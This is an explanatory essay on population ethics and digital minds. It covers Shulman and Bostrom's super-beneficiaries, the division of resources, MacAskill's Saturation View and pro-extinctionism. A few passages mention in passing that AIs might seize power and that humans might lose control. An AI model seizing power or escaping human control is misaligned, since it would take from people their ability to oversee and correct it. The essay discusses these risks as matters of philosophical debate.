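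Software can be copied quickly, so a digital population could grow as much in years as a human one would in centuries. Digital minds would also need no food or housing. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than we do. This takes more hardware, so it would not greatly reduce the resources needed for each subjective year, but it would allow one individual to benefit from far more wealth than a human can.

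Digital minds could also have more wellbeing than humans in ways that depend on what wellbeing is. If it is pleasure, human brains are probably a poor source of it. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, they could build a mind that wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars, though this is perhaps a better objection to the preference theory than an argument for building such minds. But engineers could also give digital minds ordinary wants, such as love and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

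The best size for a mind is also unlikely to be the human one. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the most efficient population consists of vast numbers of tiny minds, whereas if it grows faster, a few giant minds would be better. Human-sized minds would be best only if wellbeing per unit of resources peaks at about our scale.

### Sharing resources

If digital minds gain more from each unit of resources, the total view ranks a world higher whenever resources move from humans to them. The total view only ranks outcomes, but simple utilitarianism adds a duty to bring about the best one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under simple utilitarianism, once such minds exist we ought to give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". MacAskill denies that people must always maximise the good whatever the means.

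Even people who reject utilitarianism would struggle to divide resources between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone a basic income after AI has taken most jobs. If digital minds qualify and multiply quickly, equal payments will shrink until a human cannot live on them. If the government instead tries to give everyone equal benefits, most of the money will go to digital minds, since a sum that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year. To protect humans, the government would have to favour them openly or restrict digital reproduction.

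People could avoid the problem by never creating super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has made a similar argument against creating "posthumans" with stronger claims than ours. This approach fits the view that morality is about making existing people happy and gives us no reason to create new happy people. But Shulman and Bostrom object that, in its strict form, this view also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

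In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds," Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: humans keep everything, digital minds get everything, or digital minds get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent. They prefer the third. By a total utilitarian's standards, it is about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. By ordinary human standards, they suggest, it could be more than 90 percent as good as humans keeping everything, because a digital economy would be so rich. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a ten-thousandth of its output would be about 100,000 times the sunlight Earth receives now.

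The total view still ranks the second arrangement above the third, so a strict maximiser would accept the compromise only for some other reason, such as avoiding a conflict. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it partly because any one moral theory might be wrong. The harder problem is keeping the bargain once humans are a tiny minority. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it and will design their successors to want the same.

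MacAskill worries that a dictator could use the same technique to design loyal citizens. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral default as there is with a child. They add that a well-designed mind need not have hidden desires that conflict with its loyalty. That may answer the worry that these minds would be inwardly frustrated, but it doesn't show that the arrangement should last forever, and a society that had designed its citizens to support the arrangement would find it hard to reconsider.

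### Property or voters

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two opposite ways of going wrong. In the first, humans own digital beings and do what they like with them, as they do with software today. These beings might suffer, but even contented ones could be much worse off than they need to be. Since most future minds may be digital, the future could lose most of its value for that reason alone. Owning a being with moral status may also be wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its work. And if a digital being dies when somebody shuts it down or changes it enough, there would be an enormous number of deaths, which may be bad in themselves.

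In the second, digital beings get full rights, including the vote, and soon outnumber humans. A million digital citizens, doubling every year, would overtake today's human population in about thirteen years. They would then control most of what society did. If human values have some special importance, almost everything worthwhile could be lost, even though nobody had seized power.

Shulman and Bostrom look for rules that we would also accept for ourselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made, or require parents to put up money for their care. If people could copy themselves, the law might make them share a single vote with their copies. Similar rules for digital minds need not be unfair. But Shulman and Bostrom also endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same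 conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The vote-sharing rule would prevent people from buying elections by copying themselves, but it would also give unequal votes to beings with equal moral status. A person with 999,999 copies would have a millionth of a vote, as would each copy, while a neighbour without copies would have a whole one.

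MacAskill thinks the first error is more likely. He expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them and profiting from their work. Much of the current debate is about welfare, such as a right not to suffer, and he wants people to discuss economic and political rights too. Paying AIs for their work might give them less reason to seize power, but granting too many rights too early could raise the risk that humans lose control. He also leaves open whether the law should treat an uploaded human as a human or as a digital being.

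### The case for human continuity

Some people would welcome a digital successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that the idea has gradually gained momentum, in versions that range from opposing any harm to humans to founding a religion around AI. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres calls it "pro-extinctionism". One of Torres's examples is the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction because artificial creatures could use our resources to live better lives than we do. Shiller's argument is close to the one from super-beneficiaries, but it doesn't include the compromise.

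Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. A takeover by AIs would be terminal but not final extinction, whether or not the AIs' lives had moral value. Moorhouse and MacAskill would call it extinction if those lives had no moral value, but not otherwise.

Torres accuses people who welcome successors of playing a linguistic trick when they count posthumans as part of "humanity" and then say they oppose human extinction. In an earlier paper with Hilary Greaves, MacAskill did use "human" to include non-biological descendants of at least comparable moral status. The accusation is unfair to writers who state their definitions openly. But the wording can still mislead, since most people who hear that longtermists want to prevent human extinction will assume this means the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

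The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to want humanity to continue even if its successors would be happy. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Much of what we value, from singing to family celebrations, is human activity that would end with us. Shulman and Bostrom consider a different defence, that a species may favour its own members as states favour their own citizens. They warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression, and add that if closeness is what counts, an AI that works alongside us may have a stronger claim than a stranger on the other side of the world.

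This warning largely does not apply to Scheffler's argument, because one can want human life to continue without thinking that other minds matter less. But his argument may not require much, since 0.01 percent of resources could keep human traditions going indefinitely. That compromise would look far worse to someone who thought that only human values made a future worthwhile, because nearly all the resources would go to beings who might not hold those values.

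Torres also counts the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky among the pro-extinctionists, because he has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". The two statements are compatible, since a tragedy can be worth accepting for the sake of something else, but Torres rejects any such exchange.

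### Whether anyone would be there

A civilisation of machines that felt nothing would be worthless if wellbeing consists of pleasure. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, such a civilisation would count as extinction. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds (2026)* describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. Current AI systems have moral status only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in a non-obvious way. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, though they note that some philosophers do not think moral status requires consciousness.

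Torres doubts that uploading would produce a conscious mind, and argues that even a conscious upload would not be you. If it were, somebody could run two copies and delete one, leaving you both alive and dead, which makes no sense. This argument about identity is a serious warning for anyone thinking of uploading, but it matters less for the value of a whole civilisation. The total view adds up wellbeing regardless of whose it is, so a happy upload counts the same whether or not the original person survived.

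Doubt about consciousness matters much more, but it does not necessarily remove the reason to favour digital minds. Suppose they have only a 1 percent chance of being conscious but, if conscious, would get a thousand times as much wellbeing as humans from the same resources. Their expected wellbeing per unit of resources would still be ten times ours. A total utilitarian who maximised expected value would therefore accept a 99 percent chance of filling the universe with machines that felt nothing. The 99.99 percent compromise offers little protection, because if the machines felt nothing, humans would be safe but nearly all the resources would be wasted. It would be safer to learn more about consciousness before dividing up the resources, and in a very long future the delay would sacrifice comparatively little.

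### A society of humans and digital beings

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are heading for a world of humans and trillions of AI beings without any vision of how to share it ethically. He said that even as a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of that kind would be. The computer scientist David Duvenaud says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI.

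*Futures with Digital Minds (2025)*, a survey of expert forecasts, reported that no government or intergovernmental organisation was known to have a plan for the arrival of digital minds. MacAskill wants people to start discussing the question before their interests become entrenched. People used to owning AIs may not want to give them up, and AGI could enforce whatever property laws are in place.

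## Which digital futures would be best

A digital civilisation could treat all its members fairly and make them happy, yet achieve only a tiny fraction of its potential value on the total view. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Most people would be delighted with this future, but if it stayed within our solar system, it would be worse on the total view than a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise.

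### A narrow target

This follows because, on the total view, value is roughly linear in resources. Twice as many galaxies, used equally well, can support twice as much wellbeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A near-best future needs at least 90 percent, so a civilisation that used 95 percent of the galaxies at 95 percent of the best possible efficiency would only just qualify (0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90).

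Efficiency may be harder to achieve than scale. On the total view, each region adds to the sum independently, so some arrangement of matter must yield the most wellbeing for the resources it uses, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement could be a planet that flourishes for aeons, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect almost every other arrangement to be far less efficient. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are far larger than the rest, and the value of experiences may have one too. In a survey they cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with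 his epilepsy, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he would have made the trade.

This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But the argument can hold despite some doubt about the evidence, because even a modest chance that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the rest has a large effect on the expected distribution.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think most views that put a ceiling on value are just as demanding, even though they look more forgiving. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources, as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) similarly found that many theories that do not simply add up wellbeing agree in practice with theories that do, provided enough other beings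 exist regardless of our choices.

If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, a common-sense utopia around one star might already be halfway to it. But suppose good and bad things have separate limits of equal size. If a civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things, it would create one star system's worth of them. That would be halfway to the limit on badness and would cancel half of the greatest possible good. Subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling avoids this, but then adding one utopia to a universe of evenly balanced joy and misery could change it from being as good as extinction to being mostly great.

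### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill uses the narrow target to compare two ways of helping the future. Let S be the chance that we avoid a nearly worthless future this century, and F the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then S × F. He illustrates this with figures close to his own views, 80 percent for S and 10 percent for F, which give an expected value of 8 percent of the best feasible future.

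Making survival certain would raise this to 1 × 0.1, or 10 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1, or 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. The ratio grows quickly for anyone more optimistic about survival and less optimistic about flourishing:

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
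| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

With the figures in the table's first row, raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. But the table compares complete solutions, and nobody knows how to bring about full flourishing. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his approach. He concludes only that work on flourishing is comparable in priority to work on survival.

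### Whether people would find the target

If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible, people are more likely to reach one by aiming for it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection alone would lead most people to do so, even with superintelligent advice. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that people who learn them are not moved to act on them. If there are none, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experience is best in order to aim for the same future.

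Bargaining looks more promising to them. People with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into their utopia and leave all the other galaxies to total utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Deals are harder between groups that each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. Some groups might also extort resources by threatening to create things that others abhor, such as suffering, and might sometimes carry out the threat. MacAskill guesses in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that the future will be worth 5 to 10 percent of its potential if we survive. He had put it below 1 percent in *What We Owe the Future*.

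### The monoculture problem

If people did agree on the total view and carried it out perfectly, they would find the most efficient kind of mind and fill the reachable universe with copies of it. MacAskill finds this very unappealing. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from his work with Christian Tarsney, he calls it the monoculture problem and argues that nearly every theory of population ethics has it.

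His argument compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ greatly from one another. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most theories accept two principles:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same individuals, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second and someone is better off, the first world is better.
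- **Anonymity:** if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose a Variety has just three people, with wellbeing 8, 9 and 10. If the first two rose to 10 while the three lives stayed as different as before, the new world would be better than the old one by Pareto. By Anonymity, this new world is exactly as good as one with three exact copies of the best-off person, each also at 10, because both have three people at 10. So the three copies are better than the original three people.

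Switching to an average or critical-level view does not help, since both principles also hold on these views. Egalitarians have a further reason to prefer the copies, who are perfectly equal.

Until now nobody has had to choose between such worlds, because institutions that enforced uniformity also tended to make people worse off. But with digital minds, engineers could search for the design that produces the most wellbeing from given resources, then copy it perfectly as many times as the hardware allows.

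MacAskill thinks variety has value in itself, as well as often being useful and a sensible hedge for people who are unsure what is valuable. He argues that few people would choose to repeat their single best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. He also suggests that lives or experiences may be like Michelangelo's *David*, where a second copy is worth less than the first. One reader replied that how bleak a monoculture would be depends partly on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing requires relationships with people unlike oneself, the best unit to copy would be a whole community, and a universe of improved Earths seems much less bleak than one of identical blissful minds. A monoculture therefore need not be a warehouse of computers, but this reply does not help if wellbeing is simply pleasure.

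### The Saturation View

MacAskill's solution is to give near-duplicate experiences less weight. He imagines a map of all possible types of experience, with similar types close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and a small area around it. The first few experiences in an area make it much brighter, but later ones add less and less, and the brightness of any spot has a limit. Bad experiences have a separate map. The value of a world is the total brightness of the good map minus that of the bad one.

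A simplified illustration leaves out the effect on neighbouring types. Let x be the total wellbeing from good experiences of one type, and suppose that type contributes 1 − e^(−x) to the value of the world. The contribution starts at 0 and approaches 1 as x grows, without reaching it.

| World | Total view | Simplified Saturation View |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units in one type | 5 | 1 − e^(−5) ≈ 0.99 |
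| 2 units in each of two types | 4 | 2 × (1 − e^(−2)) ≈ 1.73 |

The first world is better on the total view, and the second is better on the Saturation View. When x is small, the two views give almost the same value. On the Saturation View, for example, 0.01 units contribute about 0.00995. An exact copy of a happy life can therefore be worth nearly as much as the original. MacAskill suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit. He compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which fails only under extreme conditions.

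The view also avoids the repugnant conclusion that enough barely good lives outweigh any number of excellent ones. Suppose there are ten types of experience, and all barely good experiences belong to one of them. Together they contribute less than 1, however many exist, while excellent experiences of the other nine types can contribute almost 9. The cap on value also rules out gambling everything on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. If a guaranteed future is worth half the maximum, a gamble that yields nothing if it fails must have more than an even chance of success to beat it.

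Much depends on the assumption that barely good experiences occupy only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill gives some independent support for this, such as the claim that creative insight has no barely pleasant form, but he is also willing to adopt the assumption because it leads to the right answers. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises him for fitting his map of the landscape to moral intuitions instead of independent facts. All theories of population ethics rely partly on intuitions, but MacAskill's has many adjustable parts, so its success with familiar puzzles is weaker evidence than it would be for a simpler theory.

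### Variety that benefits nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill concedes that favoring Variety therefore violates the Pareto principle. He replies that a world can be better because of its overall pattern, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in nature or art beyond their effect on wellbeing. His view keeps a restricted form of the principle, on which making someone better off improves the world if everyone's type of experience stays the same.

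*The reified referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sharpens Thornley's objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person gets a foot massage and the second gets a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person has a reason to prefer one world. Yet the first world is better on the Saturation View. The post admits that nobody experiences the total view's sum of wellbeing either, but answers that the sum at least counts only what somebody feels. By the same reasoning, inequality between people who never meet would be unimportant in itself, which egalitarians will not accept.

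MacAskill also replies that a person who chooses a varied life gives up having the best possible moment at every time, and has no cause to complain. This comparison is less persuasive, because that person will live through the whole varied life, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in a varied universe. MacAskill answers by treating everyone as morally part of one life, much as in the thought experiment that opens *What We Owe the Future*. Readers who took that thought experiment only as a way of making future people seem real have little reason to accept this answer.

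### Distant lives and infinite worlds

On the Saturation View, the value of creating a happy life depends on who else exists, however far away. In the simplified version, one unit of wellbeing adds 0.63 to an empty type but only about 0.004 to a type that already holds five units. Philosophers call such theories non-separable. The usual objection is that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians should not affect whether it is good to have a child today. Tarsney himself helped raise this objection to another theory in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023).

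MacAskill replies that only very similar experiences affect one another's value, so most Egyptians and aliens would make no difference. He adds that if trillions of exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new. This reply works well for ordinary choices, but less well for a future with astronomical numbers of digital minds, where the value of another galaxy of them could depend on aliens nobody will ever observe.

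Infinite worlds make the dependence worse. They are already a problem for the total view, because adding a finite amount of wellbeing to an infinite amount leaves the total unchanged. The Saturation View does better in some cases, such as when a few very different happy lives are added to a world with infinitely many copies of one happy life, which it counts as an improvement. But the reader who brought up copying whole communities also pointed out that an infinite and sufficiently varied universe would already contain every type of experience infinitely many times. Each type would then already contribute as much value as it can, so on this view nothing we did could make the world better.

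The Forethought draft concedes that we may well live in such a universe. MacAskill could accept that a perfect world is impossible to improve, but he leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include quantities larger than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Each extra happy life would then make an infinitesimal improvement. Someone who maximised expected value would act almost entirely on the possibility that the universe is not saturated, since any ordinary difference there would outweigh an infinitesimal one. That avoids paralysis, but it means basing nearly every choice on a possibility that might be unlikely.

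### Suffering with a cap

MacAskill regards suffering as the most serious problem for the view. If good and bad experiences work in the same way, repeated suffering also counts for less and less. In the simplified version, once there are ten units of one type of suffering, adding any amount more lowers the value of the world by less than 0.00005, so a new type of pleasure worth 0.0001 would justify it. He calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

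He could let suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible future would outweigh a near-certainty of bliss. He argues that any theory that maximises expected value must accept either this sort of fanaticism or something like the view that extra suffering eventually counts for very little. If the limit on badness were astronomically high, the second problem would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies, where he thinks our intuitions may be unreliable.

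Digital minds could produce such numbers, however. If a company ran enough copies of one miserable AI worker, each additional copy would eventually count for almost nothing, although it would suffer just as much as the first. MacAskill leans weakly towards thinking that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated, but for those who disagree he allows a version of the view in which all bad experiences belong to a single type. With a cap, enough suffering of one kind would make further suffering of any kind count for almost nothing in that version.

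### Beyond human-like lives

The total view favours digital minds if they turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do. On the Saturation View, they would also matter because they could have experiences that no human can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the landscape has 1,000 equally important types of experience and that human-like minds can have ten of them. A universe full of joyful and varied human-like lives could then reach at most 1 percent of the possible value. MacAskill likewise concludes that a future with a great diversity of human-inspired lives, but no strange AI or alien-like ones, might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

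Nobody knows how far the range of possible experiences extends beyond human-like ones, or whether the minds that might have them would be conscious. MacAskill also lets considered moral judgement decide which variety is worth having, so someone who saw little value in alien joys could favour a future centred on human life.

Unlike the total view, this view gives a reason to keep human ways of living even if other minds would be happier. But it would protect kinds of experience rather than *Homo sapiens*, so uploaded humans who lived in the same ways would satisfy it equally well. It also wouldn't require many such lives, since further near-copies would eventually add little value.

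Free choice might not produce the variety either. If every digital being looked for the best life for itself, they might all settle on the same one. MacAskill suggests that beings who valued variety might all prefer an agreement to live differently. But each would be better off personally leaving the slightly less good lives to others, so the agreement would have to overcome the temptation to free-ride, as with any public good.
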